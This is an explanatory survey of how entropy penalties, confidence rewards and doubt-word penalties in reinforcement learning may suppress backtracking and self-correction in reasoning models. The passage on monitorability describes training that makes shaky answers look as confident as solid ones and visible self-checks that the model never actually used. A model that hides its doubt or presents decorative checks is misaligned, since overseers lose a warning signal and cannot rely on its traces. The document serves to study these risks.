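# Does penalizing uncertainty during reinforcement learning suppress backtracking and self-correction?

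## What is penalized, and what might be lost

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the better ones more likely. Some versions of this training reward the model for high certainty or for giving the same answer every time, or penalize words of doubt. Rewards for certainty are attractive because they need no answer key. But these rewards and penalties might reduce written doubt, which sometimes leads a model to find its own mistakes and which people who supervise the model may rely on as a warning.

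Suppose someone asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. It might write the following (the example is invented):

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. Wait, is that right? Multiples of 15 are multiples of both, so I counted them twice. There are 6 of those. Going back to the sum, I get 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

This text is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The trace and the final answer together make one rollout. "Wait, is that right?" is visible hesitation, which Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) call epistemic verbalization in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. Returning to the sum is backtracking, and replacing 53 with 47 without outside help is self-correction.

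Nothing in the first sentence of the trace looks wrong, since 33 and 20 do make 53. The correction starts from doubt alone, and Kim and colleagues call this kind of correction proactive. A reactive correction follows a contradiction or failed check that has already appeared in the text. Reactive corrections were more common in every model they examined.

Without the doubt, the model would have made a confident error, answering 53 in the same even tone. The cause might be premature commitment, settling on an answer or a method (here, adding the two counts) before doing the reasoning that should decide it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) offers a simple way to look for this by comparing the answer a model gives with no reasoning to the answer it gives after a full trace. When the quick answer is wrong, the full trace often ends at the same wrong answer.

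### How training moves the probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. Much of the research on reasoning models uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works like this:

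1. The model produces a group of rollouts for the same problem. The DeepSeekMath team used 64.
2. A program scores each rollout. For mathematics the score is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for rollouts with a negative one.

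If two of eight rollouts reach the correct answer, 47, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. In the trace above, the mistaken "which makes 53" is therefore reinforced along with the "Wait" that led to its correction, while a "wait" in a rollout that ends in a wrong answer is discouraged along with everything around it. Plain GRPO doesn't treat words of doubt separately, so they should become more common where they tend to accompany right answers and rarer where they don't. A uniform penalty on uncertainty adds a push against these words whether or not the rollout ends in the right answer.

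GRPO also depends on rollouts that differ. If all eight rollouts for a problem get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. *RePO* (2025) lists three causes: problems that are too easy, problems that are too hard, and rollouts that have become too similar.

### Entropy, and a phrase with two signs

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. At position t it is

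Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v),

where pₜ(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.693 nats. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.325. If one token is certain, it is zero. Policy entropy is the average of Hₜ over the tokens a model writes ("policy" is the field's word for the rule by which a system picks its next action, here the next token).

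Policy entropy is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show where a model is uncertain. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model working on mathematics problems had higher entropy at words such as "because" and "however", where an argument can turn, than at other tokens. Two models with the same policy entropy may therefore differ a good deal in how uncertain they are at the points where their reasoning can change direction.

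Policy entropy tends to fall during reinforcement learning even without a penalty on uncertainty. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this for policy-gradient methods in general, which include GRPO: unless something counteracts it, they reduce uncertainty and may converge too early on a poor solution. In reasoning models, a fast fall is called entropy collapse, which *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a rapid concentration on a few high-probability reasoning paths. An experiment on penalties therefore has to compare the penalized model with one that went through reinforcement learning without the penalty, because a comparison with the model before training would attribute to the penalty a fall that would have happened anyway.

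Developers can act on entropy directly by adding a term to what training maximizes:

objective = reward part + β × entropy.

When β is positive, the term is an entropy bonus. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that too large a bonus leaves the policy too random to use the good actions it has found, while too small a bonus lets it collapse early and stop exploring. When β is negative, the term is an entropy penalty because it rewards low entropy.

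Some papers use "entropy penalty" for a penalty on high entropy, and others use it for a penalty on low entropy. The "lower-bound entropy penalty" in Yang and colleagues' *PAEC* penalizes low entropy. The method records the model's average entropy at selected positions in the first steps of training and sets a floor at some fraction of that value. Whenever entropy drops below the floor, it subtracts the square of the shortfall from the objective. The 2021 survey also uses the phrase when discussing terms that discourage premature convergence. From here on, "entropy penalty" always means pressure towards low entropy, regardless of a paper's own terminology, and a floor like the one in *PAEC* counts as protection.

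### Four things that go by the name of uncertainty

Token entropy is one of four quantities that researchers call uncertainty. The training pressure that acts on it most directly is a confidence reward, which scores the model higher for being certain of its output, regardless of whether the output is correct. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several such rewards, one of which is the negative of the average token entropy.

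Rollouts can disagree with one another even when each trace reads smoothly. For example, five out of eight might end at 47 and three at 53. A majority-vote reward reduces this disagreement by treating the most common answer as correct, so it would reinforce 47 here even if the right answer were 53. This is one kind of stability reward, a term that also covers rewards for few swings in uncertainty or direction within a single trace.

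In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) penalized ten words that signal doubt: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". They ran GRPO as usual but capped the advantage at −0.5 wherever the model wrote one of these words. In the example of eight rollouts, the advantage of the "Wait" that started the correction would drop from +1.73 to −0.5, while the rest of that rollout would keep +1.73. The model therefore learns to repeat the successful solution but leave out the word that started the correction.

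Finally, stated confidence is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, such as "80% sure". Calibration is how closely these estimates match actual accuracy, so about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains calibration by combining the usual score for correctness with a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The penalty is 0.81 for a wrong answer stated at 90%, 0.25 for a wrong answer stated at 50%, and 0.01 for a right answer stated at 90%. *RL-ARC* (2026) applies the same idea to confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer. Unlike the other pressures, this one can push stated confidence up or down. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports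 that ordinary training with this kind of reward makes calibration worse.

These four quantities are related and often change together. Cheng and colleagues found that sentences containing words like "verify" or "check" have higher average entropy than other sentences. But any one of the four can fall while the others do not change.

*ARES* (2025) points out that entropy is a property of the distribution from which a model draws a word, not of the word it draws. If a model writes "wait" after every result with a probability of 0.99, and a single other word takes the remainder, the entropy at that position is only about 0.06 nats. An entropy penalty could therefore leave this habit of expressing doubt untouched. A penalty on specific words can also miss doubt, because a model can phrase it differently. When Kim and colleagues blocked a list of doubt words while a model was running, the model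 sometimes expressed its doubt in other phrases.

Average token entropy can also be a poor measure of how much rollouts disagree. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, a model might be certain at every position except one early fork, where it chooses between two methods with equal probability. The average entropy is then 0.693 divided by 1,000, or less than a thousandth of a nat per token. Yet if the two methods lead to different answers, half the rollouts contradict the other half. In another case, all the entropy may come from the choice between "so", "thus" and "hence", while every rollout ends at 47.

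Stated confidence can also change independently of the doubt expressed in a trace, so a model could give a well-calibrated confidence score after a trace that expresses no doubt. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares two trained behaviours, a confidence score at the end and an uncertainty marker inside the trace. The score behaved like a readout taken at the endpoint, while the marker had a broader effect on the model's predictions for the words around it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) drops the stated score, on the grounds that it is not always stable, and instead rewards agreement among correct rollouts and disagreement among incorrect ones.

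### When a correction counts

Backtracking has a fairly settled meaning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) defines it as explicitly revising an approach when the model detects an error, and distinguishes it from verification, which is checking intermediate results. Under the stricter labelling rules in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a step counts as backtracking only if it reverses course. For example, checking that 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5 is verification, while going back to an earlier sum is backtracking.

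Chen, Wu and colleagues (*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, 2025) divide the looser term "reflection" into several activities, including reviewing the work for errors, finding the cause of an error, and changing strategy in response. They found that when models double-check an answer they have already reached, they mostly just review the work and rarely make a substantive revision.

A model has corrected itself when the earlier step was wrong, its doubt changed what followed, and the result improved. Backtracking alone is not enough, because a model can also backtrack from a right step to a wrong one. Suppose the trace had read, "That makes 53. Wait, is that right? 33 plus 20, yes, 53." This is not self-correction, because the model doubted a wrong step but then repeated it. A "wait" after a correct 47 that leads to a recount and another 47 is not self-correction either, though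 the recount may be a sensible precaution.

Researchers have ways to test each condition, but none is complete. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) marks every point in a trace where the model reaches a candidate answer, grades each candidate, and compares each one with the next. A move from wrong to right is corrective. A move from one right answer to another, or from a wrong answer to the same wrong answer, is confirmatory. Over 90% of the moves in the study were confirmatory. This method tests whether the earlier answer was wrong and whether the later one is better, but it misses errors that the model fixes partway through its algebra, before it reaches a candidate answer.

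In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) test whether a reasoning step has a causal effect on what follows. They shift the numbers in the step slightly, make the model answer immediately, and record how much the probability of its original answer changes. They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with them altered, then average the size of the two effects. They call steps with almost no effect decorative. In one example, the trace contains a correct self-check, but after the researchers corrupt the numbers before it, the model does not use the check and gives a wrong answer.

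d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, concentrate on improvement. Their definition of an "Aha!" moment requires that the model failed on the problem at every earlier stage of training, that it seldom changed course on that problem before, and that it is now right more often in traces with a change of course than in its traces overall. This is stricter than the test above in one respect, because a genuine correction need not be new. It is weaker in another, because traces with a change of course may differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with the change. Kim and colleagues get round this by cutting off failed traces partway and letting the model continue, sometimes with "Wait, is that correct?" inserted and sometimes with nothing. The continuations without the phrase show how many traces would have recovered from a fresh draw alone.

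### Three claims

The question of whether penalizing uncertainty does harm contains three claims, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

One claim is that the penalty reduces exploration during training, so the model tries fewer approaches, its rollouts become more alike, and it stops finding better solutions. Because this claim is about many rollouts taken together, a common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Ordinary training without the penalty may not improve pass@k either. DeepSeekMath reports that GRPO improved the majority answer among several samples but not pass@k, and concludes that GRPO mainly raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce. To attribute a loss to the penalty, an experiment therefore has to show that pass@k is lower with the penalty than with ordinary training.

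A different claim is that the penalty makes a model worse at correcting its errors within a single trace. The right measure is the share of wrong steps or wrong first answers that the model later corrects. Counting corrections can be misleading, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to correct. Counting "waits" is even worse. A model could stop exploring but keep this ability if it always took the same route and reliably corrected its mistakes along the way.

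The remaining claim is that removing visible hesitation may reduce monitorability, which is how well overseers can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from what they can observe. Overseers are the people or automated monitors that read traces for signs of trouble. If training removes visible hesitation, a shaky answer and a solid one may look alike to them, even when accuracy has not changed. Kim and colleagues warn of this danger in their paper on self-distillation, describing wrong answers given with unwarranted confidence.

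Expressions of doubt can be useful warnings even when they don't lead to corrections. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that traces in which a model changes course are usually less accurate than others. This is evidence against the idea that changing course fixes errors, but an overseer could use these changes to choose which answers to check. However, Zhao and colleagues caution that a monitor may be reading steps the model never used. If so, a visible self-check could reassure an overseer without good reason.

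## Theory: how an entropy penalty can lock in an early choice

Researchers were rewarding entropy decades before anyone trained a reasoning model. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, added entropy maximization to an early policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy step by step to raise expected reward. They found that the resulting method did especially well on hierarchically organized tasks. Later theorists worked out what such a bonus does in simple cases. An entropy penalty changes only one sign in the algebra, but its effect is very different.

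### One choice, with a bonus or a penalty

The simplest case is a bandit, a problem in which the policy makes a single choice from a fixed list of actions. Write r(a) for the average reward of action a and π(a) for its probability. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, training maximizes

Σₐ π(a) r(a) + τ H(π).

The best policy then makes π(a) proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. An exponential is never zero, so every action keeps some probability. A smaller τ gives more of the probability to the best action. As a function of the probabilities, the objective has a single peak, so a policy that keeps improving can only end up there. The drawback is that the policy still takes worse actions some of the time.

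With an entropy penalty of weight λ, the objective becomes

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − λ H(π).

The reward term is linear in the action probabilities and −H is convex, so the whole objective is convex. If a policy mixes two actions, the objective curves upward as probability shifts between them. Shifting a little probability in at least one of the two directions therefore increases the objective, so a mixed policy cannot be a maximum. Any maximum must be a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action.

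Every deterministic policy is a local maximum of the penalized objective, including the one that always takes the worst action. Suppose a policy always takes a bad action, and training shifts a small probability ε to a better one. The reward rises in proportion to ε, but entropy rises by roughly ε ln(1/ε), and ln(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks. When ε is small enough, the added penalty exceeds the gain in reward, however small λ is.

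The penalty doesn't change which policy is best. Deterministic policies have zero entropy, so their penalty is zero, and the one with the highest reward still has the highest objective value. But training may converge to a worse one.

### To check or to commit

Suppose a model has just written an intermediate result and can either check it or commit to it. Checking earns 1.0 on average and committing earns 0.8 (the numbers are invented). If p is the probability of checking, the objective with a penalty is

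J(p) = 0.8 + 0.2p − λH(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Its slope is

dJ/dp = 0.2 − λ ln((1 − p)/p),

which is zero at p = 1/(1 + exp(0.2/λ)). Because J is convex, this turning point is the bottom of the bowl. A policy that starts above it moves towards always checking, and a policy that starts below it moves towards never checking.

The slope can also be read as a comparison of two adjusted rewards, 1.0 + λ ln p for checking and 0.8 + λ ln(1 − p) for committing. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the penalty reduces the reward for rare actions most. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.10, the adjusted reward is 1.0 − 0.230 = 0.770 for checking and 0.8 − 0.011 = 0.789 for committing. Training therefore makes checking rarer, which lowers its adjusted reward further. This happens even though the gradient is exact and checking has the higher reward before the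 penalty.

The same weight used as a bonus gives the mirror image:

| Weight (λ or τ) | Penalty: starting below this p leads to never checking | Bonus: p under the best policy | Average reward under that bonus policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.976 |
| 0.2 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.946 |

The outcome depends on the size of the penalty, λ, and on how often the model checks at the start. A model that starts out checking 10% of the time ends up never checking if λ is 0.1, but always checking if λ is 0.05. With λ at 0.1, a model that starts at 15% also ends up always checking. It then earns a reward of 1.0, more than the 0.976 it would earn under an entropy bonus of the same size, so low entropy does no harm when the model settles on the right choice.

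The dip between the two outcomes can be very shallow. With λ = 0.1, the objective is 0.8 for a policy that never checks, 0.787 at the turning point and 1.0 for a policy that always checks. A dip of 0.013 is enough to stop a method that only increases the objective. With sampled gradients, noise could carry a policy across the dip in either direction, so the side it starts on affects the odds of each outcome but doesn't guarantee either.

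If the reward doesn't distinguish the better option from the worse one, the difference of 0.2 disappears and the turning point is exactly one half. In a two-way choice, the penalty then pushes the model towards whichever option it was already more likely to choose. Experiments with confidence rewards show the same pattern.

An entropy penalty could plausibly affect choices of this kind in real models. Cheng and colleagues found raised entropy in sentences about checking, and around error correction and rare solutions. Training can reduce a penalty on average entropy by making the model more predictable at those points.

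### Committing early without any penalty

In the checking example, removing the penalty leaves a slope of +0.2 everywhere, so following the exact gradient always leads towards checking. In their bandit analysis, Mei and colleagues proved more generally that the plain policy gradient always converges to the best action. The proof assumes exact gradients and a tabular softmax policy. A softmax policy gives each action an adjustable score, called a logit, and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The policy is tabular if every situation has its own set of logits.

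A policy that eventually reaches the best action can still take a very long time to get there. The plain policy gradient multiplies each action's update by its current probability, so rare actions gain probability slowly. Mei and colleagues illustrate this with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 gets close to the best action within 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to escape.

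The average reward at the bad start is 0.149, so both good actions are far better than average, but the second-best action has five times the probability of the best, so it grows faster. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9. The best action is then only about 0.1 better than average and has very little probability, so its updates are tiny.

The delay can be much longer in problems with many steps. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes constructed problems in which the same method needs exponential time or more, and attributes the delay to the near-zero probability of the best action.

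Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) observed early commitment directly in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a better one in another. The researchers computed the gradient exactly, without sampling noise, yet about 25% of random starting policies still ended with the lesser reward. The two solutions lay on flat regions of the objective with a valley of poor policies between them. When they added an entropy bonus and reduced it during training, none of the runs ended with the lesser reward. The bonus made the flat region around the lesser solution slope upward in many directions.

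These results don't contradict the convergence proof. For problems with several steps, Mei and colleagues assume that training can start from any situation. The agent on the grid always starts in the same corner, and a language model always starts at the prompt, so the proof covers neither case. Ahmed and colleagues also tested simulated walking robots, where more random policies often learned faster, but the size and nature of the benefit varied between environments.

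Sampling can also lock a policy into an early choice. A policy-gradient method usually subtracts a baseline from each reward and makes the sampled action more likely if the result is positive. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied a bandit with two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Subtracting −1 from a reward of 0 leaves +1, so even the worse action becomes more likely whenever the policy tries it. The policy then tries it more often, which raises its probability again. The paper calls this committal behaviour. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the policies settled on the worse action, and the share rose with step size.

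The result holds for natural policy gradient, a variant without the factor that slows learning about rare actions. Chung and colleagues proved that plain policy gradient converges to the better action in the same bandit. They also built a three-action example in which natural policy gradient can fail even with the baseline that minimizes noise, because that baseline can lie below the reward of the second-best action.

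Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a general trade-off. If a method learns only from its own samples, has no outside information about which action is best, and is certain to reach the best action eventually, its shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/t after t steps. A method that learns faster under the same conditions has some chance of never reaching the best action. Their proof covers a single choice with noiseless rewards.

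GRPO avoids the trap in Chung's two-action example. Its baseline is the group's mean reward, so a rollout becomes more likely only if it scored above that mean. The mean approximates the policy's expected reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves, again in a simplified setting, that the sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy when the baseline is the expected reward.

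But the reward can favour checking over committing only in groups that contain both. If a model checks 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no check, as do 53% of groups of 64. Every rollout in such a group commits, so the advantages cancel and the reward has no effect on that choice. An entropy penalty still favours committing. To keep the model checking, the reward's effect in the groups that contain a check must outweigh the penalty's effect in all the others.

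### Why entropy falls during ordinary training

A short identity describes when training raises entropy and when it lowers it. For a small change in the policy, the change in entropy is

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δ ln π(a)),

where the covariance runs over actions drawn from the policy. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Differentiating H gives −Σ Δπ(a)(1 + ln π(a)). The changes in probability sum to zero, which removes the 1, and writing each Δπ(a) as π(a) Δ ln π(a) turns the remainder into a covariance. Entropy therefore falls when actions that are already likely gain most, and it rises when unlikely actions gain most.

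Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, connect this to rewards. Under natural policy gradient with step size η, each logit changes by η times the action's advantage A(a), so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), A(a)).

Under the plain policy gradient, π(a)A(a) replaces A(a). Both versions assume a tabular softmax policy and steps small enough for a first-order approximation.

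In the checking example with no penalty, the natural-gradient version gives a rise or fall in entropy depending on how often the model already checks. If it checks 10% of the time, checking has an advantage of 0.18 and committing has −0.02. The covariance is −0.040, so entropy rises as training shifts the model toward checking, the better option. If it already checks 90% of the time, the covariance is +0.040 and entropy falls. A fall in entropy therefore shows only that training is strengthening an existing preference, which may be a good one.

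An entropy penalty adds λ ln π(a), up to a constant, to each action's advantage. This raises the covariance between ln π and the advantage by λ times the variance of ln π. That variance is positive whenever the action probabilities are unequal, so the penalty's contribution lowers entropy regardless of which action is right.

Cui and colleagues tested the identity by training the openly available language model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They treated each complete response as one action and found that the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on problems that were easy for the model. They also calculated a covariance for each token. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

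In practice, researchers have to estimate the covariance from sampled tokens because, as *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, GRPO assigns no advantage to tokens the model didn't sample. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which a first-order estimate closely tracked the exact change in entropy.

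The identity also leaves out clipping, a standard part of GRPO that stops a token's probability from changing too much in one update. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.5 can gain up to 0.1 before clipping zeroes its gradient, while a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded rollouts at random. A random reward is unrelated to how likely a rollout was, so the covariance is zero and the identity predicts constant entropy. With clipping, entropy still changed, and their analysis shows that clipping lowers it. Part of the entropy collapse in ordinary training may therefore come from clipping rather than from anything the model learns from the reward.

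### A fitted law and its critics

Entropy often falls very early in training. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming problems without an entropy bonus or other measure to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the total entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. More recently, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar problem in a search agent, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

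Across their runs, Cui and colleagues fitted the relation

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 0.33 at an entropy of 1 nat, 0.44 at 0.5 and 0.50 at zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

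Cui and colleagues interpret this as a trade of entropy for performance, in which the model stops improving once its entropy is used up. If the formula were a causal law, an entropy penalty would improve performance, since lower H always means higher R. A more cautious reading is that learning the right choices both raises accuracy and lowers entropy, as in the checking example when the model already checks most of the time. The formula would then describe ordinary runs without predicting what happens when someone changes entropy directly. Cui and colleagues doubt that the formula is universal, because studies with other models or other training data had found different patterns.

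Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) changed entropy directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy kept rising while entropy hovered around that level, so the model did not have to lose entropy to improve. Three ordinary GRPO runs and the run with the bonus ended with entropies between 0.018 and 0.309, a 17-fold range, but their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks stayed between 44.1% and 45.4%. The correlation between entropy and accuracy during training also varied by task, from +0.63 on an instruction-following test to −0.89 on a programming benchmark.

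This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy. It also fits poorly with the expectation that entropy collapse greatly hurts performance, because the collapsed runs scored about as well on average as the others. The run with the lowest entropy had the lowest pass@64, at 71.3%, but the highest, 74.4%, came from an ordinary run rather than the run with the entropy floor.

Jin and colleagues also tested a real entropy penalty, with a weight of 0.001, alongside the usual reward for correct answers. Before training, the model generally gave higher probability to tokens in its correct responses than to tokens in its incorrect ones. Ordinary GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Adding the penalty strengthened these effects, while entropy bonuses weakened them. Even this small penalty therefore made the model more confident in its errors than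 ordinary training did. The experiment measured token probabilities and did not test whether the model backtracked less or corrected fewer mistakes.

Studies also differ on which rollouts drive the fall in entropy. Entropy collapsed most severely when Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and it stayed high when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) instead traces the early fall mainly to incorrect rollouts, which had higher entropy than correct ones. Both may be right, because reinforcing correct rollouts could remove uncertainty that shows up mostly in incorrect ones.

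### From one choice to a long text

The bandit and tabular results do not apply directly to a language model writing thousands of tokens. A tabular policy has separate logits for every situation, whereas a language model uses the same parameters everywhere. Checking that helps on hard problems might therefore survive on problems where the model rarely checks. A penalty that makes the model more decisive in routine passages could also make it more decisive where it should stop and check.

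A long trace also gives a model many chances to check, so a low probability of checking at each position need not mean that the model rarely checks. For example, a model that writes "wait" with a probability of 0.02 at each of 200 positions will write it at least once in 98% of traces.

Even a small penalty can be unsafe, however, because the turning point depends only on the difference in reward divided by λ. That difference is also small if the model can still check later, because checking at one particular position then adds little to the expected reward. If checking now gives an expected reward 0.002 higher than carrying on and λ is 0.001, the ratio is 2, as in the example with 0.2 and 0.1, so the turning point is again 0.119. By this rough calculation, a probability of 0.02 would be well below it.

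A bonus has a different problem when there are many options. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 earns 1 and the rest earn 0. With a weight of τ = 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives the right token a probability of only 18%, because the tiny probabilities of all the other tokens add up. With τ = 0.05, the right token gets 99.98%. Halving the weight changes the bonus from one that ruins the policy to one that barely affects it, which fits the trouble Cui and colleagues had in finding a useful weight for a simple entropy bonus. Mei and colleagues (2020) add that a bonus encourages exploration without regard to what the policy has yet to learn, so the policy keeps trying an option known to be bad as readily as an untested one with the same estimated value.

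High entropy can also be a sign of failure. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which randomness drowns out the learning signal, as the opposite danger to entropy collapse. In the unstable runs that *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examined, entropy rose sharply as reward began to collapse. Suppressing the tokens expected to raise entropy the most made training more stable. Pressure against uncertainty can therefore help when it acts on the right tokens at the right time, but a uniform penalty isn't targeted this way.

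The lock-in argument is about how often a model starts a check, not how well it checks. A model driven to p = 0 might still find its mistake if prompted to look. The argument also depends on checking being worth 0.2 more than committing. If checks seldom change the answer, a penalty that removes them does little harm.

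## Theory: why a reasoner gains from stopping to doubt

Whether checking is worth more than committing depends on what happens within a single trace, whereas exploration concerns differences between rollouts. A model could start half its rollouts with one method and half with another, and score well on pass@k, without ever switching methods partway through one.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a task that separates guessing correctly from recovering after a wrong guess. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. The standard algorithm learned to label the training pictures correctly, so it never needed a second guess on them. On new pictures it sometimes guessed wrong, and then it repeated the same wrong guess at every step. An agent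 that ruled out each label after it failed did better on new pictures, although both had scored the same in training.

Randomness helps an unsure agent, but remembering failed guesses helps more. Suppose an agent guesses what a new picture shows until it is right, and the picture shows a coat with probability 0.6 and a shirt with probability 0.4 (the numbers are invented). An agent that always guesses "coat" never gets the shirts right. The best agent without memory guesses at random, in proportion to the square roots of the two probabilities, and makes 0.98 wrong guesses on average. An agent with memory can guess "coat" and then "shirt", which reduces the average to 0.4 without any randomness. Ghosh and colleagues proved that an entropy bonus, which ignores what the agent is unsure about, can fail badly in problems like this.

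### When it pays to switch

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models. A Bayes-adaptive agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about which problem it faces, updates those probabilities as results come in, and maximizes its average reward across the hypotheses. It may therefore act to learn from the result. In the paper's proof, one leaf of a branching tree hides a reward, and each leaf is equally likely to hold it. With ten levels of two-way choices, an agent that can't adapt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the reward, while an agent that goes back from an empty leaf and tries another always finds it.

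That proof gives the agent a reliable signal at every wrong leaf. A deployed model gets no reward while it reasons, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it has to judge its own results. Suppose method A solves a problem with probability 0.6 and otherwise method B does. The model tries A, inspects the result, and switches to B if something looks wrong. If the inspection flags a wrong result with probability s and a right one with probability f, then

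chance of a right answer = 0.6(1 − f) + 0.4s.

| Inspection | s | f | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: commit to A | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated to errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Doubt that doesn't track errors is worse than no doubt. If every doubt leads to a switch, doubting helps only when more than half the doubts fall on wrong results. Kim and colleagues found that in four reasoning models, only about 24% of the doubts raised without an explicit error fell on wrong results. But a doubt usually leads to a recheck, not a switch. At 24%, rechecking helps if it is more than about three times as likely to correct a wrong result as to spoil a right one.

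The gain also shrinks as a problem becomes familiar, and the model has almost nothing to gain on a training problem it has solved many times. If it is 95% sure of A, even the good inspection lowers its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.895.

Zhang and colleagues therefore prove that, on known problems, a policy that never backtracks can earn the maximum reward. Making a mistake and correcting it uses more tokens than going straight to the answer. If token use isn't penalized, a policy that errs and recovers can do equally well, but training doesn't favor it. They tested this by limiting GRPO responses to 32 tokens. The model learned to skip its reasoning and write only the answer. Its training accuracy eventually matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems.

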